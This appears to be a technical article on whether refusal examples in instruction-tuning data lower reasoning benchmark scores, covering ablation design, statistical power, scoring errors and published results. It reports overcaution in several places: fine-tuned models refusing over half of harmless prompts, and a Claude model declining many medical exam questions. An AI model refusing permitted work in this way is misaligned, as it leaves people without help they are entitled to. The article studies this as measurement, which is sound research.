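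### Deleting a message or a conversation

When a refusal is in the middle of a chat, the developer also has to decide how much to delete. Removing only the refusal leaves two user messages in a row, a defect that Bekbayev and colleagues filtered out of their own chats. Removing the request as well fixes this, but the user's next message may be "Why not?", which no longer makes sense. Cutting the chat off before the refused request keeps it coherent but loses everything that came later. Deleting the whole conversation is simple but can discard many good answers because of one refusal.

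Instead of deleting a refusal, the developer can leave it in the text and exclude its tokens from the loss, so that it serves as context but the model doesn't learn to produce it.

The choice can change the amount of data removed several times over. If a share $p$ of answers are refusals, spread at random, and each conversation has $k$ answers, the share of conversations with at least one refusal is

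$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With refusals making up 10 percent of answers and four answers per conversation, this gives 34 percent. Bekbayev and colleagues removed about a third of their data but don't say whether they deleted messages or conversations. The original share of refusals and similar answers could therefore have been a third, or much closer to a tenth. (Refusals tend to cluster in the same chats, which makes the difference smaller than the formula suggests.)

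The question hardly arises for datasets made up mostly of single exchanges. Djuhera and colleagues found that 95 percent of Tülu 3 consists of single exchanges, whereas 70 percent of SmolTalk, another open dataset, has several turns. Tulu2Mix falls in between. The filter removed whole rows, but the dataset's creators had already split long ShareGPT conversations into blocks, so a deleted row could be only part of a conversation.

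### How much of a dataset is refusals

Published estimates of the share of refusals in a dataset range from about 6 percent to a third, partly because researchers counted different things. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the original size of Tulu2Mix as 326,154 examples. Filtering removed roughly 8 percent of them, leaving about 300,000. The true share of refusals may well have been higher, because phrase lists can miss many of them.

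| Dataset | Rows | What the share counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoatChat and Guanaco | About 108,000 (estimate) | Aligned answers, by an unpublished rule | About 33% |
| Tulu2Mix | 326,154 | Rows removed by keyword | About 8% |
| Filtered Tulu2Mix plus WildJailbreak | About 500,000 | Harmful prompts paired with refusals | About 20% |
| Tülu 3 | 866,138 | All safety data (110,800 rows) | 12.8% |
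| Tülu 3 | 866,138 | Refusals of harmful prompts (52,123 rows) | 6.0% |

The size of Tülu 3 varies by version, and Djuhera and colleagues report 0.94 million examples in the release they studied. Chang and colleagues list three sources for its safety data: WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot. More than half of the 110,800 safety examples are not refusals of harmful prompts, so a developer who deleted the whole set to remove refusals would also lose many of the ordinary answers that teach a model when not to refuse.

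## Designing a comparison that isolates the refusals

The simplest test of refusals is to train one model with them and another without. Bekbayev and colleagues did this, but deleting a third of their data also shortened the training and may have changed the mix of topics. Additional arms can separate these effects from the effect of removing refusals. Each arm needs several training runs and many test questions, because scores often differ by only a few points.

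### Five arms

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 rows, including 6,000 refusals of harmful requests and 4,000 of harmless ones. Comparing models fine-tuned on five versions of this dataset would settle most of the doubts about the 2023 experiment.

| Arm | Helpful answers | Refusals | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 90,000 | 10,000 | Starting point for the comparisons |
| Refusals removed | 90,000 | 0 | Whether deleting the refusals changes the score at all |
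| Random rows removed | 81,000 | 9,000 | Whether deleting any 10,000 rows would do the same |
| Refusals replaced by helpful answers to other prompts | 100,000 | 0 | Whether the score still changes when the number of rows doesn't |
| Refusals of harmless prompts replaced by helpful answers to the same prompts | 94,000 | 6,000 | Whether the answers matter, rather than the topics of the prompts |

The most obvious gap in the 2023 experiment is the lack of a comparison with random removal. If deleting 10,000 random rows raises the score as much as deleting the refusals, the refusals were probably not lowering it. If deleting the refusals raises it more, the cause could be either the absence of refusals or the larger number of helpful answers, because that arm keeps 9,000 more of them than random removal does.

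Training one model with the refusals deleted and another with them replaced by helpful answers to other prompts helps show whether refusals damage the model or merely take up space. If they damage it, deletion alone should raise the score. If they merely take up space, deletion should leave the score about the same, and only replacement should raise it.

All five arms should train for the same number of steps (parameter updates). With a batch size of 512, one pass takes about 195 steps for 100,000 rows and 176 for 90,000. The smaller arms can repeat some rows to reach 195 steps. Stopping the full-data run after 176 steps instead would reproduce the random-removal arm, because it would skip a random tenth of the rows.

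Two training runs with the same number of steps can still differ in how much text the model learns from. If refusals make up a tenth of the rows and average 20 tokens, while helpful answers average 400, the refusals contain only about 0.6 percent of the answer tokens. Replacing them with ordinary helpful answers would give the model roughly 10 percent more text to learn from. Replacing them with short helpful answers avoids this problem and also helps to show whether refusals in particular lower the score, or short answers in general.

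The same-prompt arm controls for topic by keeping each prompt and replacing the refusal with an answer, so only the target changes. Deleting a refusal to discuss drug doses would also remove the question about drug doses from the dataset. This method works only for harmless prompts, because helpful answers to harmful ones would train the model to assist with harm, which is a different experiment.

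For harmful prompts, researchers can vary the form of the refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* did this with 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, keeping the prompts and training settings the same in every arm. The safety answers contained a bare refusal, only the reason for refusing, or both. Dropping the refusal and keeping the reason lowered the MMLU score of Llama-3.1-8B by 5.8 points but raised that of Mistral 7B by 4.3. Both changes are far larger than the sampling error on a test of that size, yet they point in opposite directions. The likeliest causes are differences between training runs and in how the models format their answers. (None of the three arms omits the safety data, so the comparison can't show what refusals cost in total.)

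A developer who can run only two arms should probably compare the full data with the version that replaces the refusals with helpful answers to other prompts, because the two have the same number of rows and training steps.

### No arm is free of refusals

Removing every refusal from the fine-tuning data doesn't produce a model that never refuses. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which had been pretrained but not trained for chat. The base models refused 48 percent of them on average, and the corresponding chat models refused 90 percent. Both groups refused about 3 percent of harmless requests.

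ChatGPT refusals that leaked into the pretraining text may be one cause, but probably not the only one, because LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests. According to the post, other researchers had also found refusals in the base version of Llama 2 7B, the starting point of the 2023 experiment.

The exact refusal rates depend heavily on the prompt. In a further check, reported in the discussion of the post, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13 percent of harmful requests, but it refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant.

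The comparison is still valid because every arm starts from the same model, but it measures the effect of adding refusals to a model that already refuses some requests. The arms' behaviour may also differ less than their training data, as it did on XSTest's harmful prompts for the models trained with and without Tulu2Mix's refusals.

Replacement rows can also change how often a model refuses, even if they contain nothing about safety. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven chat models on small samples of ordinary data. Training on Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 points in all 21 runs, with a median rise of 22. GSM8K problems raised it that much in only one of the seven models. These models had already had safety training, so a base model might respond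 differently.

Researchers should therefore measure how often the model in each arm refuses harmful and harmless requests. If two arms refuse each kind equally often, different refusal rates can't explain a gap in their reasoning scores, but the refusal examples in the fine-tuning data still could.

### Random removal and repeated runs

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how to use random removal and repeated runs, although their question was which rows in Tülu 3 make a model easier to jailbreak. For each of 939,343 rows, they estimated the gradient, which describes how training on that row would change the model's parameters. They then removed the 20 percent of rows whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers and, in another arm, a random 20 percent.

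Each arm was trained three times with different random seeds. The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

| Model | Full data | Random 20% removed | Gradient-selected 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 19.8 ± 2.5 | 21.3 ± 1.2 | 22.4 ± 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.3 ± 0.1 | 15.4 ± 0.2 | 15.8 ± 0.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 14.4 ± 0.4 | 14.3 ± 0.3 | 13.6 ± 0.6 |
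| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 ± 1.3 | 31.1 ± 2.3 | 31.6 ± 1.4 |

Removing the gradient-selected rows seems to have raised Qwen's score by 2.6 points over training on the full data. But removing random rows raised it by 1.5 points, so most of the improvement may have nothing to do with the choice of rows. Even the 1.5-point gain could easily be chance, because its standard error is about 2.8 points.

The number after the ± is one standard error, the standard deviation of the three runs divided by $\sqrt{3}$. It measures the uncertainty of the average; single runs vary more. For Qwen 3 1.7B on the full data, a standard error of 2.5 implies a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, so two runs on identical data could easily differ by six points. On GSM8K the same arm scored 52.6 ± 8.2, which implies a standard deviation of about 14.

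Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. A 95 percent interval based on three runs extends about 4.3 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 1.96. For 19.8 ± 2.5, the interval is about 9 to 31.

The training settings list only one step count, 2,297, which suggests that all the arms trained for equally long. The experiment also offers some indirect evidence about refusals. The gradient filter removed about 40 percent of the rows from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two sources of Tülu 3's safety data, whereas random removal would take about 20 percent. Yet the two arms' MMLU-Pro scores differ by at most 1.1 points in any of the four models. This is a weak test, because the filter changed many other things and many of the rows it removed from those sources may have been ordinary answers.

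In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and compared several datasets. Late in the project, they discovered the problem with single runs when they retrained one arm with only the seed changed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This spread was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

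As a control, they also trained on 15,607 random rows. This gave a score of 69.0, compared with 69.5 for the 15,607 rows with the best-structured reasoning, so their selection method apparently gave no real benefit.

The number of runs needed per arm depends on the standard deviation between runs, $\sigma$, and the true gap, $\Delta$:

$$k \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

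With their standard deviation ($\sigma$) of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs per arm for a 90 percent chance of a significant result if the true gap were 6.3 points, and about 40 if it were 3.2. Their budget allowed neither. Results vary much less in some other set-ups. The full-data runs of Llama 3.2 1B had a $\sigma$ of only about 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro, so three runs might be plenty. It makes sense to repeat one arm a few times to estimate $\sigma$ before running the rest.

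Occasional failed runs can be especially misleading. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that when Llama 2 was fine-tuned on data with 40 percent wrong labels, one seed showed no drop in performance, another dropped 11 percent and a third collapsed completely. Training only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the typical result.

Refusal rates also need to be measured over repeated runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one small Llama model scored from 0.73 to 0.82 on harmfulness depending on the seed. Cao and colleagues found that, with the model and dataset held fixed, compliance with harmful requests differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

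### How many questions a test needs

The same reasoning applies to test questions, using the sampling error from the 2023 experiment. If two arms have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of questions each must answer to reveal a gap of $\delta$ is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{\delta^2}$$

Adding the 0.84 to the usual significance threshold of 1.96 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of that size. Detecting a 2-point gap takes about 9,800 questions per arm when accuracy is near 50 percent. HumanEval has 164 questions, so it can reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more when accuracy is near 10 percent.

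Scoring both models on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because some are easy for both models and others are hard for both. At the typical correlation of about 0.5 between their scores, the number falls by half, to about 4,900. The table shows the smallest gap each benchmark can detect with 80 percent power, ignoring differences between training runs.

| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy near | Smallest gap, different questions (points) | Smallest gap, same questions (points) |
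|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 50% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| BBH | 6,511 | 50% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 50% | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 50% | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 50% | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 10% | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| AIME24 | 30 | 50% | 36 | 26 |

Small gaps are therefore often weak evidence of a real difference between models. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for this kind of analysis, re-examined a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

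*EmoRSS* (2026), which presents a method for reducing refusals of emotional requests, shows how much the pairing can matter. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 MMLU questions before and after applying the method. The model got 41 questions right that it had previously got wrong, and 22 wrong that it had got right, so its score rose from 58.4 to 60.3 percent. If these were results on two separate sets of questions, the standard error would be 2.2 points, more than the whole gain. But the other 937 questions came out the same both times. Among the 63 that changed, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 41 to 22 only 2.3 percent of the time. (Two separately trained models would disagree on more questions, so pairing would help them less.)

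On a small test, researchers can also have each model answer every question several times. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. This helps only if the answers vary, and Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how much they vary) just to make the scores steadier. Neither pairing nor repeated answers reduce the variation between training runs.

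A gap that isn't significant also doesn't prove that refusals are harmless, because the test may have been too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests, which set in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible. For example, a developer could decide to accept a loss of up to 2 points and add the refusals only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below 2. The same paper recommends a null test on two samples of the same model. For fine-tuning, this could mean comparing two runs of the same arm. If these comparisons are often significant, the error bars are too narrow.

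### Refusing or reasoning worse

With a perfect scorer, the earlier breakdown of a benchmark score reduces to $(1-r) \times a$, the share of questions answered times the accuracy on them. When the comparison model has accuracy $a_0$ and declines nothing, the loss has two parts:

$$a_0 - (1-r)\,a = r\,a_0 + (1-r)(a_0 - a)$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 50 to 45 percent and the second model declines 6 percent of the questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is 45 divided by 0.94, or about 47.9 percent. Refusals account for 3 points of the drop (6 percent of 50), and worse answers account for the other 2.

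Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested Anthropic's model on 1,273 medical exam questions from the MedQA benchmark. It declined 17.4 percent of them and scored 79.7 percent overall, but 96.6 percent on those it answered. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.8, scored 95.0 percent with almost no refusals. By overall score, the newer model looks 15 points worse at medicine. Scoring only the answered questions removes that gap, but it assumes that the declined questions were about as hard as the others, which may be wrong.

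The declined questions were not a random sample. About 92 percent came from the basic-science part of the exam, compared with 45 percent of the questions the model answered. They also seem to have been fairly easy, since 215 of Claude Fable 5's 258 misses, counting refusals, were on questions that all three comparison models got right. (Many of the refusals in the study arrived as empty responses, which suggests an outside filter. The case illustrates the arithmetic and says little about the effects of fine-tuning.)

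One remedy is to compare the arms only on questions that both answered. Another is to ask the declined questions again with a different prompt. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) used a second prompt that made the models answer every question they had first declined, so accuracy could be measured on the whole set. When two prompts both produced an answer, the results agreed more than 90 percent of the time, so changing the prompt had little effect on accuracy. But a new prompt doesn't always produce an answer. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the prompt for 1,115 questions about rare diseases that Claude Fable 5 had declined, the model still declined 91 percent of them.

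Models often refuse too few questions to explain a large drop in their scores. *HealMed* (2026) measured outright refusals of medical questions by four commercial models in nine languages, and the highest overall rate was 0.44 percent. At that rate, refusals would lower a model's score by less than half a percentage point. A small model fine-tuned on a large share of refusals could refuse far more often, so researchers still need to measure the refusal rate in each arm of the comparison.

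### Correct answers that score zero

Scoring errors can be much larger than the effects of refusals. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a MATH500 score of 19.2 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model included for reference. The developers' own *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 75.5 on MATH, the larger benchmark from which MATH500 takes its problems, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives 73.7 on MATH500 itself. The 19.2 is therefore almost certainly due to the scoring set-up rather than the model's mathematical ability.

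Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. That limit probably isn't the cause, because this model doesn't write long chains of thought. The prompt or the way the software extracted the final answer is a likelier explanation. In the same results, a reasoning model scored 4.3 percent on MMLU-Pro after one form of safety training, although guessing among ten options would score about 10 percent. A score that far below chance usually means the scorer found no usable answer to many of the questions.

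Token limits matter more for reasoning models, which can reach the limit before they give an answer. If safety training changes how long a model reasons, its score under a fixed limit can rise or fall without any change in ability. Researchers should report how many responses reach the limit in each arm.

Changes to the prompt and to answer extraction can move scores by several points. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a BBH scorer that searched for fixed phrases such as "So the answer is X" and often missed answers worded slightly differently. After the researchers asked for answers in a marked format and accepted more phrasings, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 62.7 to 70.4 percent.

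These errors are most serious when they affect one arm more than another, as they can if fine-tuning changes how a model presents its answers. In the Greek experiment, the run that fell to 68.7 left out the requested answer line on 41 percent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 percent in the other two runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also found a loss of 3.0 points on commonsense questions, and the loss appeared in all 12 of the fine-tuned models they checked. When they asked the same questions in a stricter answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Repeating the training would not have exposed this scoring error, because it affected every run.

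A study of refusals can avoid mistaking a change in formatting for a change in willingness to answer by counting correct answers, wrong answers, refusals and unreadable answers separately. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) instead counts every response without a readable option letter as a refusal, including ordinary answers in free text.

Running a second grader on the saved answers takes little work and can change the conclusion. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base model on MATH500 with the standard grader. With a grader that was better at recognising equivalent mathematical expressions, the gap was 0.8 points.

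## Results when refusals are mixed with other instruction data

In mixed training, adding or removing refusals has so far changed reasoning scores by little more than the noise. Scores on MMLU, which showed the most reliable gap in the 2023 experiment, barely change. BBH scores may fall by a point or two, but a loss that small in the published runs could be due to chance or to a change in how the models word their answers.

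### Taking the refusals out of Tulu2Mix

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports the closest later test. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, the base model of the 2023 experiment, once on the original Tulu2Mix and once on a version without the roughly 8 percent of rows that a keyword filter had flagged as refusals.

| Benchmark | With refusals | Without refusals | Change after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
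| MMLU | 49.8 | 49.5 | −0.3 |
| GSM8K | 34.0 | 35.0 | +1.0 |
| BBH | 42.4 | 45.0 | +2.6 |
| HumanEval (pass@10) | 35.6 | 36.4 | +0.8 |

Three of the four scores were higher without refusals, as Bekbayev and colleagues would expect, but the MMLU score was 0.3 points lower. In the 2023 experiment, the model without aligned answers led by 3.7 points on MMLU. The standard error of the 0.3-point gap is about 0.6 points, so a true gain of 3.7 points would almost certainly have shown up in this test.

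The GSM8K gain probably amounts to two more correct answers. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* doesn't state how many of the 1,319 test problems it used, but it took most of its evaluation methods from an earlier project, described in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which used a random sample of 200. The later paper's scores are consistent with that sample size. It reports GSM8K results for 43 models, and every one is a whole or half number, as any score on 200 questions must be. With 1,319 questions, only about one score in five would be a whole or half number. A 200-question test can reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more, even when both models answer the same questions.

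The BBH gain is harder to dismiss because it is nearly twice the gap in the 2023 experiment. If the researchers scored all 6,511 items, which is not confirmed in the paper, the gain is about three times its standard error as calculated with the simple formula.

That calculation leaves out the effect of differences in training, which can be large. Ivison and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the full Tulu2Mix, refusals included, and their model scored 48.5 on BBH, compared with 42.4 for the later researchers' model. The later researchers followed the same recipe, but to save computing power they used smaller batches and cut training examples off at 2,048 tokens instead of 8,192, which shortened 63,900 of the 326,154 examples. The two models were only 0.6 points apart on MMLU and 1.3 on HumanEval, but the 6.1-point gap on BBH was more than twice the effect of removing the refusals.

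### Adding up to 200,000 safety examples

The researchers also started from the filtered dataset and added examples from WildJailbreak. Every run kept all of the roughly 300,000 general examples, so the safety data didn't replace any ordinary answers. In the largest run, 100,000 of the 500,000 rows were refusals and another 100,000 were answers to harmless prompts.

| Safety examples added | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval (pass@10) |
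|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 35.0 | 45.0 | 36.4 |
| 20,000 | 49.2 | 31.5 | 45.9 | 34.7 |
| 40,000 | 49.1 | 29.5 | 42.7 | 40.0 |
| 80,000 | 49.5 | 33.5 | 42.8 | 37.7 |
| 120,000 | 49.3 | 29.5 | 42.1 | 35.6 |
| 160,000 | 49.7 | 33.5 | 40.8 | 39.6 |
| 200,000 | 49.7 | 33.0 | 42.4 | 38.7 |
| Harmful half only | 49.3 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 37.2 |

MMLU scores stay within half a point of the starting score. GSM8K and BBH scores vary more, but without a steady trend. For example, the GSM8K score is 4 points higher with 80,000 safety examples than with 40,000, but it is back at 29.5 with 120,000.

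All seven models with safety data score below the baseline on GSM8K, but the baseline is a single model. If it scored high by chance, that would exaggerate the loss in all seven comparisons.

A second set of runs suggests that luck played a part. The researchers repeated the experiment with half the general data and between 2,000 and 60,000 safety examples, in 24 combinations. This time the baseline scored only 26.0 on GSM8K, and 22 of the 24 models with safety data beat it.

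| Benchmark | Average change, full general data (6 runs) | Average change, half the general data (24 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| GSM8K | −3.3 | +4.4 |
| BBH | −2.2 | −0.7 |
| HumanEval (pass@10) | +1.3 | −1.9 |

(The six runs are those with 20,000 to 200,000 examples from the whole of WildJailbreak.)

Safety data appears to lower GSM8K scores in one set of runs and raise them in the other. HumanEval scores appear to do the opposite in each set. Neither pattern is good evidence of a real effect.

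GSM8K scores across the 24 smaller runs have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise, though the runs also differ in their safety data. If the models were equally good at arithmetic and their answers had the typical correlation of 0.5, their scores on 200 shared questions would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. So there is no sign that the amount or type of safety data affected GSM8K scores.

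The drop in BBH is the most likely to be a real loss. Scores fell on average in both sets of runs, and they seem to have fallen slightly more with larger amounts of safety data. With the full general data, the three models with the least safety data averaged 43.8, and the three with the most averaged 41.8. With half the general data and a mix of direct requests and jailbreaks, BBH fell from 43.6 at 20,000 safety examples to 40.8 at 60,000.

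But other runs don't fit this pattern. When the researchers added only the direct requests to the full general data, the BBH score was 45.9, above the baseline. When they added only jailbreaks to half of the general data, the score did not decline steadily. The BBH scores of the 24 smaller runs have a standard deviation of 1.0, so two models would often differ by a point or two by chance alone.

A real fall in BBH scores could also come from how answers are scored. According to *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the scorer relies on the phrase "So the answer is", so a model that words a correct conclusion differently would usually get no credit. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of conversational GPT-3.5 answers could plausibly make such differences in wording more common. The GSM8K scorer is less sensitive to wording because it takes the last number in the response.

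The run with only the harmful half of the safety data is the harshest test of refusals in this set. That model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, yet its benchmark scores were much like those of the other models. It had apparently learned to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks, and few benchmark questions look like that. It refused only 10.0 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are short questions containing alarming words, compared with 8.4 percent for the model without safety data.

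Poor safety data did not obviously harm reasoning either. The researchers tried a mix of three older sources. In two of them, people had compared pairs of chatbot answers, and the researchers used the preferred answers as targets. They suspect that many of these answers were better than the alternative but still not good. The resulting model complied with 66.0 percent of HarmBench's harmful requests, compared with 59.1 percent for the model trained without safety data. But it scored 49.2 on MMLU, 33.5 on GSM8K, 43.6 on BBH and 35.9 on HumanEval, all within the range of the WildJailbreak runs.

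### Smaller doses and easier benchmarks

A few weeks after the 2023 experiment, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues published *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), an early test of mixed safety data. They added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 rows of Alpaca. GPT-3.5 wrote the safety answers, most of which were refusals. They fine-tuned the original LLaMA 7B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the model's own unchanged.

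| Safety examples added | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 |
| 100 | 76.88 | 34.2 | 79.65 |
| 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 |
| 1,000 | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 |
| 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 |

The scores barely change, and the results for Falcon 7B, another open model, are similar. But these benchmarks test very little multi-step reasoning. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a short passage, OpenBookQA asks elementary science questions, and PIQA asks which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work.

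Multiple-choice tests are also a poor way to detect refusals. The software that Bianchi and colleagues used normally scores these tests by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers. The model doesn't write a reply, so it can't refuse.

This helps explain how the scores stayed flat while the model became far too cautious. With 2,000 safety examples, about 9 percent of the data, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. The researchers suggest that the training data had too few harmless prompts that looked dangerous. They are also certain that enough safety data would eventually damage the model's general behaviour, though they never added enough to see this. LoRA may have helped keep the damage small, since they applied it to only two kinds of weight matrix and gave it a very low rank, which limits how complex the changes can be.

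Bianchi and colleagues note that Meta's researchers had already reported something similar for Llama 2, where safety data had no significant effect on helpfulness as long as there was enough helpfulness data. That result is about how useful people find the answers, so it is weak evidence about reasoning.

### Leaving the safety data out of Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is a better test of reasoning because it uses a newer model and a wider range of benchmarks. Its developers trained Llama 3.1 8B once on the whole dataset and once without the safety data, which makes up about 12 percent of the rows. Just under half of the safety data are refusals of harmful prompts.

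| Benchmark | With safety data | Without safety data | Difference made by safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 | +0.1 |
| BBH | 67.9 | 68.3 | −0.4 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.9 | −0.7 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 32.6 | −1.1 |
| DROP | 61.3 | 59.4 | +1.9 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 84.5 | +1.7 |
| HumanEval+ (the same problems with stricter checks) | 81.4 | 79.6 | +1.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 45.5 | +1.3 |
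| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.3 | 29.5 | −0.2 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 72.8 | 71.0 | +1.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of open-ended answers) | 12.4 | 12.4 | 0.0 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 74.7 | +18.4 |

Adding the safety data raised the safety score by 18.4 points and changed no other score by more than 1.9 points. Scores on BBH, GSM8K and MATH were slightly lower with the safety data, while scores on DROP and HumanEval were slightly higher. The losses are all small enough to be due to chance. The average over the eleven non-safety benchmarks was 57.1 with the safety data and 56.5 without it.

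The experiment seems to have been sensitive enough for its flat result to be informative. When the developers left out the mathematics data instead, GSM8K scores fell from 76.2 to 64.1 and MATH scores from 31.5 to 23.5. A loss of similar size from refusals would have been obvious.

The noise was also fairly small for the 8-billion-parameter model, with overall averages between 59.8 and 60.1 across five runs with different seeds. The 70-billion-parameter model was less stable, with averages between 70.0 and 72.6 across three runs. Individual benchmarks vary more than averages do, so these results don't rule out a real loss of a point on MATH.

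The comparison has two weaknesses as a test of refusals. Removing the safety data took out its ordinary answers along with the refusals, and if those answers help reasoning a little, they could hide a small loss caused by the refusals. It also shortened training by about an eighth, and there was no control run with random rows removed instead. Neither weakness seems likely to hide a large effect.

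### Changing the wording of the refusals

*Refuse without Refusal* compared three versions of the same safety answers, containing only the refusal, only the reason for it, or both. The MMLU scores of two models moved in opposite directions, and GSM8K scores were also inconsistent across the four models in the full results.

| Model | Test | Refusal only | Reason only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
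| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 50.7 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| | GSM8K | 56.0 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| | Average of six tests | 53.9 | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 43.6 | 50.9 | 46.6 |
| | GSM8K | 31.2 | 35.4 | 32.1 |
| | Average of six tests | 46.2 | 47.7 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 62.1 | 61.3 | 64.9 |
| | GSM8K | 58.2 | 65.0 | 58.5 |
| | Average of six tests | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 67.6 | 67.9 | 69.3 |
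| | GSM8K | 81.9 | 69.2 | 76.1 |
| | Average of six tests | 61.0 | 58.7 | 60.0 |

The average scores across the four models barely differ, at 54.3 for the refusal alone, 54.0 for the reason alone and 54.4 for both. Some individual scores differ much more. Mistral's best and worst scores on MMLU are 7.3 points apart. On GSM8K, Qwen scored 12.7 points lower with the reason alone than with the refusal alone, while Gemma scored 6.7 points higher.

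If the wording really affected arithmetic, it would be odd for the same change to help one model and hurt another this much. The results may also be less stable because the training was short and intense. Each model went through 1,280 examples ten times, with about 200 parameter updates at a learning rate of 1e-4.

The wording did consistently affect over-refusal. Llama answered 39 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on both the refusal and the reason, and 71 percent after training on the reason alone. Adding "Thank you for asking!" before each reason in the training data lowered the second figure to 44 percent. A fixed opening seems to cause much of the over-refusal, even when it is friendly.

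No form of refusal in the study was reliably better or worse for reasoning than the others. The study can't show whether including refusals weakens reasoning, because every arm included some refusals.

### Why the 2023 gap might have been larger

The table shows the 2023 experiment and the three later comparisons most similar to it. Each figure is the score with refusals minus the score without them, in percentage points.

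| Data | Share of refusals | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoatChat and Guanaco (2023) | About 33%, including other aligned answers | −3.7 | −1.4 | −3.1 |
| Tulu2Mix, original and filtered | About 8% | +0.3 | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| Filtered Tulu2Mix, with and without 200,000 safety examples | About 20%, plus as many harmless examples | +0.2 | −2.6 | +2.3 |
| Tülu 3, with and without safety data | About 6%, plus other safety data | +0.1 | −0.4 | +1.7 |

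BBH scores are lower with refusals in all four rows, which is the best evidence so far for a small general decline in performance. This evidence is limited because the second and third rows share a baseline model and the Tülu 3 difference is well within its error. HumanEval scores are higher with refusals in some rows and lower in others.

The results conflict mainly on MMLU. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, raising the share of refusals from zero to a fifth did not lower MMLU scores. The larger share in the 2023 dataset is the simplest explanation for the conflict, but the damage would then have to begin rather suddenly somewhere between a fifth and a third.

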